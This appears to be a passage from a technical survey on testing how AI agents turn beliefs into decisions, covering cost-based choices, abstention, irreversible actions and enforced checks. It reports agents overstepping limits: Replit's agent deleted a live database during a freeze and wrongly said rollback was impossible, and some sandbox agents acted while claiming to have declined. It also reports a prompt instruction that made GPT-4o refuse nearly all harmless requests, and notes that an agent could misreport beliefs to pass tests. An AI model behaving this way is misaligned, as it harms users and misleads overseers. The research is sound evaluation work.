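| Model | Reasoning | Total loss | From belief | From acting against belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Medium | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
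| GPT-5.4 Mini | None | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | None | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Reasoning mostly reduced the loss from acting against beliefs. In GPT-5.4 Mini, it doubled the loss from inaccurate beliefs but halved the total loss. Gemini 3.5 Flash made better choices than its reported beliefs implied, like the agent in the third row of the earlier table.

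Some of the loss from belief may come from the choice of reference. Sun and colleagues generated the outcomes so that the probability depended only on how many features were active, but didn't tell the models this. A model could equally well use the frequency among past cases that matched the new one exactly. When the five-feature answers were scored against that frequency, average total loss fell by 25%, and for GPT-5.5 with reasoning it fell to about zero. There may be only a handful of exact matches on five features, so a careful statistician would probably pool similar cases, but the prompt didn't say which cases were similar. Before attributing loss to an agent's beliefs, a tester should check that the reference probability follows from the information the agent was given.

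A further experiment with GPT-5.5 tested whether an agent acts against its reported belief because it can't apply the costs to a probability or because it chooses using a different probability from the one it reports. The researchers gave the model its own reported probability and the costs, without the evidence. With reasoning, it always made the choice that fit them, compared with 98.4% of the time when it reported and chose in separate sessions. Its few lapses in separate sessions therefore came from using a different probability. Without reasoning, it made the fitting choice 87% to 90% of the time in every version, which suggests it had trouble applying the costs.

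Improving a model's forecasts may not improve its decisions, and vice versa. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to decide on hail warnings. Training it only on forecasts cut the loss due to inaccurate forecasts by 0.125, but its total loss fell by only 0.024 because more of its choices contradicted its forecasts. When the forecast stayed in the conversation while the model chose, total loss fell by 0.111. Training it only on decisions cut total loss by 0.184 but hardly improved its forecasts.

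### Two tests that assume nothing about preferences

Separating an agent's forecasts from its choices requires knowing the cost of every outcome. Outside a test, the agent may not have been told what a failure costs, so a choice that seems to contradict its forecast may only reflect a different assumption about costs. For example, an agent that holds back at a 10% chance of failure may be assuming that the repair would cost 250.

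In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found two conditions that a reported probability must meet whatever the agent prefers. One, called sufficiency, is that the agent's action should give no further information about the outcome once the tester knows the reported probability.

Suppose a model reports a 20% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 20 of them turn out to be ill. The reports look perfectly calibrated, but the model diagnoses illness in 40 patients, of whom 16 are ill, and clears the other 60, of whom 4 are ill. A missed illness is equally bad for each patient, so the model's preferences can't explain why it diagnoses some patients and clears others when their reported risk is the same. Chance can't explain it either, because choosing at random would produce diagnoses at the same rate for ill and healthy patients. The model must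 be using information that its reports leave out.

The test assumes that a model's preferences depend only on the action and the patient's true condition. If they could also depend on the patient's details, they could explain any pattern of choices, and no model could fail. A model that defers on every elderly patient for some unrelated reason would therefore fail if age predicts the illness. A model can also fail because of rounding, if it distinguishes 16% from 24% but reports both as 20%.

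The other condition is monotonicity, which means that choices shift consistently as the reported probability rises. With two actions, the share of one must rise and never fall. If the model can also defer, the share of deferred cases may rise and then fall as the model becomes more confident that the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a number between 0 and 1 for how much more it is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. For instance, clearing a patient might get 0, deferring 0.6 and diagnosing illness 1.

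| Reported probability | Clear | Defer | Diagnose | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.56 |
| High | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |

The average rises at each step, so these choices pass. A model fails only if no set of numbers produces such a rise. A model that reliably cleared the patients it predicted were ill and diagnosed those it predicted were healthy would also pass, with the numbers reversed, so the tester has to check the direction separately.

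The study used four medical settings: heart-disease cases based on electrocardiograms, diabetes records, and two probability models built by a paediatric expert, one for children with fever and one for children who cry. GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout each assessed 200 cases per setting, five times per case. They gave a probability in one session and chose in another whether to diagnose illness, clear the patient or defer.

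All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the sufficiency test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted who was ill from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the other models. The reduction was largest for heart disease (16%) and smallest for fever (2%). Correcting the reported probabilities for general over- or underestimation didn't remove the failures.

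The monotonicity results were better. Choices clearly shifted with the reported probability in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in 6 the data could not rule out that they stayed flat at some point. The remaining combination, Llama 4 Scout on fever, violated monotonicity.

An agent that always makes the same choice passes the sufficiency test by default, because a constant action carries no information, so the sufficiency and monotonicity tests belong together. On the diabetes data, the actions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning improved the predictions by 0.00%, and its monotonicity score was exactly zero. Almost constant choices would produce this pattern.

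An agent that passes both tests chooses like some roughly rational decision-maker who believes the reported probabilities. Passing doesn't prove that the agent holds those beliefs, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### Working out the costs from the choices

If choices do shift with the reported probability, the tester can work backwards to the costs they imply. Suppose a model has to diagnose or clear each patient and switches to diagnosing at a probability of 20%. At that point the two mistakes are equally costly on average, so

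0.20 × cost of a missed illness = 0.80 × cost of a false alarm

and the model acts as if a missed illness costs four times as much as a false alarm. This gives the tester something to show the person the agent works for, who may disagree with the ratio.

Asking the model for its costs is much less reliable. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the same four models and settings. Costs fitted to each model's choices accounted for 61% to 82% of those choices, while the costs the models claimed to use accounted for 24% to 60%. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers set them to match those same choices, but the claimed costs did poorly even without that comparison.

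Putting a model's own earlier probability into the prompt raised the match to between 85% and 100%. It also changed the costs its choices implied, and the models deferred less. A tester who adds this probability to help the agent is therefore testing a somewhat different agent. Stating the desired costs in the prompt usually moved choices in the right direction, but for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the implied costs moved the wrong way in a quarter of cases.

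### One belief behind sixteen answers

A single reported probability is a noisy measure of whatever drives an agent's choices. Smolin and Wilder instead inferred one belief per case from the answers to all 16 of their questions. They used 500 cases from each of three domains, including kidney-disease screening.

Three of the questions asked for a likelihood, as a number, a range or a step on a scale. The other 13 asked for decisions. One of these gave no standard for deciding, and the rest came in matched sets of three. For example, a model might have to decide whether to screen a patient under a rule to screen when the chance of kidney disease was at least 20%. It might then have to decide again given that missing the disease was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, and decide whether to accept a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 otherwise. Someone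 who maximises expected value would switch from no to yes at a 20% chance of disease in all three.

The researchers gave each case one number between 0 and 1 and used part of the data to learn how the answers to each question varied with it. For new cases, they estimated the number from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the prediction ranks two cases in the right order when the model's actual answers to them differ. Random guessing gives 0.5.

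The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Using two numbers per case instead of one didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the predictions held up in a domain or question style that the researchers had left out of the fitting, but for weaker models they got considerably worse.

The inferred belief also came close to passing the sufficiency test. In the capable models, the remaining link between decisions and true outcomes was below 5% of the outcome's base rate. Yamin and colleagues tested single reports, so some of the failures they found may come from noise in one answer rather than from information the model left out of its report. The models and domains differ, though, so this is only a plausible explanation.

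A high concordance is weak evidence that a model follows instructions, because the fitting lets each question have its own switching point. A model told to screen at 20% that reliably screens at 60% would still be predictable. Smolin and Wilder looked at the switching points separately. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, switched close to the instructed points. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B switched further from them, and their switching points changed with the wording. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when no bet was involved.

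### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Abstention tests whether a model applies a switching point to its confidence in its own answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, from January 2026, a correct answer earned 1 point, declining to answer earned 0, and a wrong answer cost a penalty λ that the prompt stated. A model with confidence c should answer when

c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, that is, when c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

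The confidence required to answer is 50% at a penalty of 1, 91% at 10 and 99% at 100, so a model should decline more questions as the penalty rises.

The ten models tested barely changed how often they declined to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, their decisions matched their stated confidence in 12% to 62% of cases when the penalty was 10 or more. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

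The researchers also calculated what each model would have scored if software had applied the rule to its stated confidence. Comparing that score with the actual score gives the same split as before, except that the baseline is declining every question, which scores 0.

| Model | Actual score | Score if choices had followed stated confidence | Always declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0 |
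| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0 |

Nearly all of GPT-5 nano's loss came from acting against its stated confidence. More than half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss would have remained even if it had followed the rule, because its confidence was far too high. Yet its decisions matched its confidence the most closely of all ten models. A model that is always certain and answers everything is perfectly consistent, so belief-action coherence can't be used as a measure of accuracy.

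A rising abstention rate wouldn't have proved that the models were following the rule either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training. The scoring rule gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above t. With t at 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

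Moon's check on single questions is worth copying. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, answering it at 0.9 is inconsistent unless its belief has changed. Without the added line, one version made this kind of inconsistent choice on 40% of the questions. Moon then gave the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to submit it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.037. These small models couldn't apply the rule even when given the probability, whereas GPT-5.5 did so without error.

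When the prompt doesn't state a threshold, the tester can estimate the one the agent uses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with an extra option to abstain. The researchers fitted a curve relating a model's confidence to its chance of abstaining, and took the threshold to be the confidence at which the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. They included each question's difficulty in the fit, because a model may decline questions that look hard without using its confidence in its own answer.

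### Bets against stated beliefs

Models can bet against their own stated beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for the probability of future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market's probability and asked them to bet up to $100. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 85% should bet against it, because the event is overpriced. No model's bets matched its stated beliefs more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

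As a control, the researchers had the models bet on a fair coin when the market gave heads 25% or 75%. Six of the seven always chose the right side, which suggested that they understood the task. But neither side of a fair coin is more probable, so this control can't detect one of the most likely mistakes, which is betting on the more probable outcome regardless of the price. A better control would be a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with heads priced at 85%. A model making this mistake would bet on heads, even though tails is the better bet at that price.

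The models may have sensibly moved part of the way towards the market's probability when they saw it, but that can't explain a bet on the wrong side. A model that goes from 70% to 80% should still bet against an event priced at 85%. Noise could explain some of these bets, since the same model might produce a belief of 90% in a fresh session. Noise matters most when belief and price are close, so a tester should report how often models bet on the wrong side when the two are at least 20 points apart.

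The size of the gap also depends on how the tester measures belief. Pal and colleagues asked models for a number, sampled repeated answers, or read the probability that the model assigned to the reply "true" or "yes". Average consistency across their experiments differed between these methods, although the researchers didn't apply every method to every model. They accept that possibly none of the methods captures the belief a model acts on.

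The models also had a search tool that would reliably find the right answer, and were told to use it only when unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but there was no relation for some combinations of model and measure. Better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent across the experiments (the average correlation between calibration and consistency was 0.17), though seven models are too few to say much.

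### Why the studies seem to disagree

Smolin and Wilder describe capable models as coherent, but in the penalty and betting experiments, models ignored their own confidence. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the tests require.

| Demand on the agent | What it can still get wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Act more readily on cases it considers likelier | The point at which it switches | Concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 for capable models (Smolin and Wilder) |
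| Switch at the point that the stated costs imply | The probabilities themselves | 98% agreement for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, 87% without (Sun and colleagues); almost no response in small open models (Moon) |
| Abstain whenever that pays better | Nothing that affects the score | All ten models scored below always declining on very hard questions (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*) |

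An agent that answers every question on which its confidence is above 50%, whatever the penalty, meets the first demand because it never skips a question while answering one it is less confident about. It fails the second because, when a wrong answer loses 10 points, it should answer only if its confidence is above 91%. If it answers a question on which it is rightly 60% confident, it loses 3.4 points on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 10). Another agent might apply the correct threshold but be far too confident in its answers, and so fail only the third demand.

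The studies also tested different models. The most favourable results come from the two studies of September 2026, which included the newest models. Pal and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Moon's main experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

Age doesn't explain everything, because Gemini 3 Flash did well on Sun and colleagues' cost tables with reasoning and badly on the penalty test. The most likely explanation is that the model judges an outside event and picks one of two labels in the cost tables, whereas in the penalty test it judges its own answer and has to withhold it, which goes against training that rewards answering. But none of these studies gave the same model identical costs in both kinds of task. Until one does, a tester shouldn't assume that an agent that weighs costs well in one kind of task will do so in the other.

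### Changing the forecast and the price

Most of these studies compare reports and choices across cases that differ in many ways. A tester who controls the task can change only the probability. In the lunch example, the tester would keep the hall at £400, set the marquee at £40, £120 or £240, and at each price vary the chance of rain from 5% to 65% in steps of 10 points. An agent that minimises expected cost starts booking the marquee when the chance of rain passes 10%, 30% and 60% at those three prices.

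An agent that switches at 30% at every price ignores the cost, and one that books more often at lower prices but equally often at every chance of rain ignores the forecast. Switching points of about 7%, 20% and 40% would be consistent with each other, because an agent that treated the hall as costing £600 would choose all three. That figure may reflect excessive caution or a fair allowance for the host's embarrassment, and the host can say which.

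Running each of the 21 combinations 20 times gives 420 runs, enough to locate the switching points roughly. In half of these runs, the tester should replace the stated chance of rain with weather data from which the agent has to estimate it, and ask for that estimate in a separate session. If the agent switches at the right points with stated chances but at the wrong ones with the data, the separate estimates show whether it misjudged the chance of rain or judged it correctly but didn't use it. Testing whether the prediction in the agent's written reasoning produced the choice requires editing that text.

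## Testing the weight given to delayed and irreversible consequences

The worst result at the lunch is a £400 bill on the same day. Agents that work on software and accounts can cause losses that are irreversible or that appear months after the agent has finished.

### A job that usually works

Suppose an agent has to move a company's data to a new database. The migration works 95% of the time and gains the company 100. The rest of the time it destroys records and loses 2,000. Going ahead at once is worth

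0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −5

on average. The agent could first try the migration on a copy, which costs 10 and reveals whether the real one would fail. If it would, the agent leaves the old database alone and loses only the price of the check. The same job is then worth

0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85.

An agent that considers only the most likely result compares a gain of 100 without the check to a gain of 90 with it, and skips the check. A tester who watches the results may not notice, because there is a 60% chance that ten unchecked migrations all succeed.

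The check isn't always worth its cost, though. If an engineer can restore a backup for 100, a failure costs 100 instead of 2,000. Going ahead without the check is then worth 90, and checking first is worth 5 less. A check that costs 10 is worthwhile only when a failure costs more than 200. If the check costs more than 95, the company does better to keep the old database, which is worth 0, than to pay for the check.

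Real checks are imperfect. If the check misses one failure in ten, the value of the job falls from 85 to 75. If it also wrongly stops one sound migration in ten, the value falls to 65.5.

### Costs that come later

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks, and consequences beyond the horizon don't affect its choice. Discounting is more gradual, because it gives a consequence less weight the later it comes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) writes the value of a delayed reward as

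V = λ(t) × r

where r is the reward and λ(t) is the weight for a delay of t. A common choice is λ(t) = δ^t, which shrinks the weight by the same proportion in every period.

Suppose a failed migration corrupts records silently, so that the loss of 2,000 arrives t months later. An agent that discounts by 10% a month (δ = 0.9) counts the expected loss as 100 × 0.9^t. If the check costs 10, this agent skips it for delays of 22 months or more, because the discounted loss is then less than the price of the check. An agent that ignores losses more than 12 months away skips the check for delays of 13 months or more. The tester can distinguish the two by raising the price to 40, which lowers the discounting agent's threshold to 9 months and leaves the other agent's at 13. Testing six delays at two prices, with 20 runs of each combination, takes 240 runs.

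Some discounting is sensible, because money later is worth less than money now. But a company that borrows at 7% a year should pay 10 for the check even if the loss is 33 years away, so an agent that stops paying for it when the loss is 22 months away discounts far too steeply for that company. The prompt should also specify whether anyone could find and repair the corrupted records in the meantime. Otherwise an agent may skip the check because it expects a repair, not because it discounts the loss.

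Psychologists usually measure discounting by offering a smaller sum now or a larger sum later. This method works badly on language models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered later sums of about $25, $55 and $85, and most models, including several reasoning models, did not become consistently more willing to wait as the later sum grew. A model may also recognize the questions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation about a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and an immediate sum that falls from 20 cents to 13. When asked to explain its answers, the model identified the questions as a classic experiment and said it had answered from typical human behaviour. A work task such as the migration has no well-known human answer for the model to copy, and the tester can set the discount rate by specifying whose money is at stake.

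Delay can also be useful, because an agent that waits may learn something. Suppose the migration has worked and the agent can delete the old database, which saves 30 in storage this month. There is a 5% chance that a fault in the new database will appear within the month, and keeping the old one would then prevent a loss of 2,000. The option value, which is the value of being able to decide after learning more, is 0.05 × 2,000 = 100. After subtracting storage, keeping the old database is worth 70. If tests have already ruled out the fault, the agent has nothing to learn by waiting and should delete it. An agent that keeps the old database in both cases isn't weighing the option value.

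### Pairs of tasks that differ in one fact

These calculations suggest three pairs of tasks. In each pair, a single fact about the migration changes and everything else stays the same.

| What differs | First version | Best choice | Second version | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can undo a failure | A failure loses 2,000 | Check (85) | A backup can be restored for 100 | Go ahead (90) |
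| When the loss arrives | The same day | Check (85) | A year later | Check (85) |
| The price of the check | 10 | Check (85) | 120 | Keep the old database (0) |

An agent that always checks gets the second version wrong in the first and third pairs. An agent that never checks gets the first version wrong in all three pairs. The middle pair controls for impatience, because even at a discount rate of 7% a year, going ahead is worth only about 1.5 when the loss is a year away.

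The agent should find the changed fact in a source it would normally use at work, such as a backup log. The word "irreversible" in a prompt could make a model cautious without considering the consequences, as the alarming words in the refusal tests might. The tester should therefore include some runs that combine alarming wording with a working backup, and some that combine calm wording with no backup.

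*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The paper's experiments with files show that restoring a saved copy can do damage by erasing whatever a colleague has written since. Similarly, restoring the company's backup a day after the migration would erase that day's orders. A tester who describes a failure as reversible should therefore specify how soon someone would notice it.

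The closest published test of the first pair is in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations match, so the agent should ask which one to cancel. The paper compares how 13 older models behaved when the action was final and when the tool's description said it could be undone and a restore tool was available. When the action could be undone, four models acted more often by 21 to 44 percentage points in one kind of task, and three did so by 29 to 38 points in another. These models seem to respond to reversibility. Acting first is defensible in the reversible version if the agent then tells the user about the other match. But when the search result included the number of matches, 11 of the 12 models that acted mentioned the other match in at most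 half of the runs in which they acted.

A larger benchmark, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite, but it doesn't test the effect of irreversibility. It gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one version and should refuse or ask in the other. Models correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something and on 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prospect of irreversible effects makes no difference. However, the two groups contain different tasks, and a change may be easy to undo. A proper test would need the same task in a reversible and an irreversible version.

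### Replaying a run from a saved state

If an agent skips the check and the migration fails, the tester may want to find out whether checking would have helped. To do so, the tester can restore the system to its state just before that decision, run the check this time and let the agent continue.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built on this method. Small models did back-office work for a simulated online shop, and other models proposed one replacement action for each failed run. The software repeated every action up to the chosen step and confirmed that each result was identical to the original. It then carried out the replacement, and the original agent continued the task from there five times. As a control, the software also repeated the agent's own action at that step and had the agent continue five times. The effect of the replacement is the difference between the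 two success rates.

The control is essential because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without changing any action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the control, a useless correction would appear to cause those successes. The control can also show that a correction is harmful. One model proposed changing a refund from 2.66 to 12.26, and all five continuations failed. With the agent's original refund, three of five succeeded.

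The tester also has to decide how to handle chance in the environment. If the saved state fixes the outcome of the migration, a replay shows what the check would have achieved on that day, which is an ex post judgment. For an ex ante judgment, the software must draw the outcome afresh in each replay, and rare failures then require many replays. Five unchecked migrations all succeed 77% of the time, which would make the check look like a waste of 10. If the tester knows the failure rate, a better method is to use it directly in the calculation and replay only what depends on the agent. Replay also can't undo effects outside the tester's control, such as an email that has reached a real customer.

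### CrashGym and the value of experiments

In a simulation, the tester can run every option and so measure performance regret exactly. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) used this to measure how much experiments improve a decision. In a simulated market that is about to crash, an agent has to choose between forcing a heavily indebted trader to sell half of its holding in advance and placing a standing offer to buy. Which is better depends on details of the market that the agent can't see. In some conditions, the agent could first test the interventions up to eight times in a laboratory copy of the market with different random events. The simulator then ran both options in the target market and scored the agent's choice against the better one.

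GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model with complete results in the main study, which used 24 new markets and 48 decisions per condition.

| What the model could use | Average regret | Best option chosen, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the market only | 8.878 | 30 |
| Experiments that always returned one fixed result from another market | 6.509 | 33 |
| Experiments in a copy where traders adapt, as in the target | 3.785 | 37 |
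| Experiments in a copy where traders' strategies stay fixed | 2.660 | 44 |

Lu and colleagues define the value of experimentation as the regret without experiments minus the regret with them. For the copy with adapting traders, this value was 5.092, a 57% reduction in regret, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 9.5. But regret was also lower with a fixed result from another market, which had no information about the market at hand. The difference in regret between real and fixed results was 2.724, and its interval included zero. Part of the benefit may come from general information about crashes or from the extra steps of using a tool.

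In an earlier exploratory study, regret fell with experiments for all four models tested. The researchers also ran a simple program that saw the full laboratory results and picked whichever option did better in them. Its average regret was 0.59, so the laboratory results contained nearly all the information needed. GPT-5.6 Sol came close at 0.76, but Luna's average regret was 4.55. The models saw only summaries of the results, which may explain some of the difference.

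CrashGym doesn't charge for experiments, so it doesn't test whether an agent knows when checking is worth the cost. Only two of the three experiments were informative, and repeating one returned the same result, yet Luna made 4.7 calls on average in the copy with adapting traders. At 1 per call, Luna's calls would have used up almost the whole gain of 5.092, while running the two informative experiments once each would have cost 2. Charging for experiments would let CrashGym test the same judgment as the migration task.

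### A year in a simulated company

Long simulations add consequences that build up over time. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026) tested 12 models, each of which ran a simulated company for a year in three separate runs, starting with $200,000. The agent chose contracts and assigned eight employees to them. Each finished task permanently raised the pay of the employees who worked on it, and repeated work for one client eventually halved the effort that client's tasks required. About a third of the tasks came from dishonest clients, and these tasks grew to at least three times the stated work after the agent accepted them.

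Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with more than $1 million. Two other models made a profit, and the remaining seven ended with less than their starting capital.

An agent's final balance measures how its decisions turned out overall, but not whether it foresaw their consequences. Ranking agents by balance can therefore put one that hardly looked ahead above one that worked out the right rule but didn't follow it. Gemini 3 Flash ended with $394,000 on average and never went bankrupt, although it repeated the same four commands every turn and rarely inspected a task before accepting it. It accepted 12 tasks from dishonest clients and failed all of them, but earned enough elsewhere to cover the losses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with $103,000 and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one run, it wrote down a correct formula for whether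 staff could finish a task before the deadline, and a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them.

He et al. attribute Sonnet's failure to a gap between reasoning and execution. The instructions may also have contributed, because the system prompt told every agent to run several tasks at once when possible, which is what Sonnet did when it broke its own rule.

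The balance also depends on how much history an agent sees. Each agent saw only its last 20 turns, plus notes it had written to itself. Showing 30 turns instead raised GPT-5.4 Mini's balance by 123% but cut the number of tasks GPT-5.4 completed by more than 60%. Luck and starting conditions matter too, since Opus averaged $1.27 million over three runs but earned only $750,000 in one of them.

The logs offer better evidence of foresight. An agent could look up how much work a task needed and how fast each employee worked, so it could foresee missing a deadline because of understaffing. The tester can compute the finishing date, ask the agent to predict it before accepting the task, and replay the decision with more staff. An agent can't identify a dishonest client until that client's first task goes wrong, so only accepting later tasks from the same client can count as failing to use the evidence.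 Testers need other tasks to tell whether an agent is planning or just repeating choices that worked before.

### Destructive actions in real use

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, posted on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent then said that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. The agent had misjudged the consequences before deleting the database, and afterward it misjudged whether anyone could undo the deletion.

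The same month, Anuraag Gupta published an account of asking Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Each file it then tried to move overwrote the one before. One quick command to list the new folder's contents after the first move would have exposed the problem.

Accounts like these come from sessions that went wrong, so they can't show how often such losses occur. Sandbox tests can measure rates, but only for invented tasks. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it carried out the action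 or delivered the result but claimed to have declined.

### Checks before acting, and what they cost

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared the simplest remedy, an instruction to be careful, with a check that software enforces. The test used 120 hazardous requests in personnel and server administration that lacked some required information, confirmation or permission, and 24 harmless requests that supplied it. Each of seven models handled the requests without a safety policy, then with one in its prompt, and then with software that inspected every tool call. The software checked for missing fields, confirmed the state of the system, and had a separate model judge whether the user had approved the action.

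The next table gives the results for two of the models. The last column applies them to the migration, assuming that 5% of jobs are hazardous and that neither stopping a job nor running the check causes any loss.

| Model | Safeguard | Hazardous requests stopped | Harmless requests completed | Value per migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 79.2% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction | 83.3% | 4.2% | −12.7 |
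| GPT-4o | Enforced check | 90.0% | 91.7% | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 80.0% | 45.8% | 23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Instruction | 81.7% | 62.5% | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Enforced check | 90.8% | 91.7% | 77.9 |

With the instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 harmless requests, and the migration job would be worth less than doing nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both counts. Across all seven models, the enforced check stopped 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous requests and allowed 75% to 92% of the harmless ones. Because there were only 24 harmless requests, each one changes the percentage allowed by about 4 points. All the tools were simulated.

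Zhao and colleagues found the same unevenness when they added a prompt line limiting action to what the user's words authorised. Of 36 older models, seven became selective and still acted when only one record matched, while sixteen mostly stopped acting even then. The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, didn't need the line. When the search showed one reservation but reported two matches, they opened the second every time and never cancelled either. When the search returned one reservation with no sign of another, they cancelled it in 93% to 100% of runs. An agent can't check records its tools don't show, so better tools may prevent more errors than better instructions. Listing both reservations, instead of showing one and a count, cut the older models' rate of acting from 54% to 20%.

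Another common proposal is to ask the user for approval before every action that is hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also required approval for anything that could send data out after the agent had read some. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of these runs would have succeeded without any request. A cruder rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have required approval 1,895 times, so sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the interruptions. The reversibility rule caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks the researchers could trace, while the cruder rule caught 18. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web pages as a possible route for leaks. Recorded runs can't show how users would answer, and people who see many requests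 may start to approve them without reading.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe software that decides which actions to check by multiplying the probability that an action is wrong by the harm it would do. It then picks a safeguard that suits how reversible the action is. In a simulation of 20-step tasks, 32.8% of tasks suffered a serious error without checks. With the same computing budget, the rate was 14.8% when the software checked the actions it was least sure of and 7.0% under the new rule, which sent 8.7% of actions to a person. Using only one kind of check, regardless of reversibility, raised the rate to 15.5%. These results depend on assumptions, such as that human approval removes 96% of errors. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every safeguard, the rate rose to 21.0%. Nobody has yet tested the rule on a real agent.

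*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) proposes a rule that makes an agent more cautious when its regret score passes one threshold and hands control to a person when the score passes a higher one. The score combines repeated prompts, slow replies, refusals and lost trust, so it measures a user's irritation more than the loss from a worse choice. In simulation, the rule nearly eliminated unnoticed failures. Applied afterwards to recorded runs of seven models on 208 harmful tasks, it raised refusals for only two models, both of which already refused more than 80%. Because these runs covered only harmful tasks, they can't be used to determine how many harmless ones the rule would have stopped.

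A second model can also watch the agent. In the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, a supervisor saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. The five supervisors raised the success rate of the 62 runs that were heading for failure by 31 to 46 points. In the 25 runs that were going to succeed, Claude Haiku 5.5 intervened once as supervisor and GPT-6 Luna eight times. These interventions did almost no damage because the agent still finished its task, but they would be more of a burden if each one needed a person's attention. A useful agent also fails far less often than the agent in this test. If 5% of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, the same rates would produce about 38 needless interventions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and about 304 with GPT-6 Luna, to catch at most 50 failures.

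## Testing how known outcomes change later decisions

An agent whose database migration has failed may have to migrate another database next week. Whether it should change its approach depends on what it can learn from the failure. A tester therefore has to know which results are informative about the next decision before judging whether a change was right.

### When a failure is evidence

Suppose an agent exports sales records every night with one of two tools. According to the log, one tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60%). Last night the agent used the better tool and it failed. That brings its record to 202 of 241, which is still 84%, so the agent should use it again tonight.

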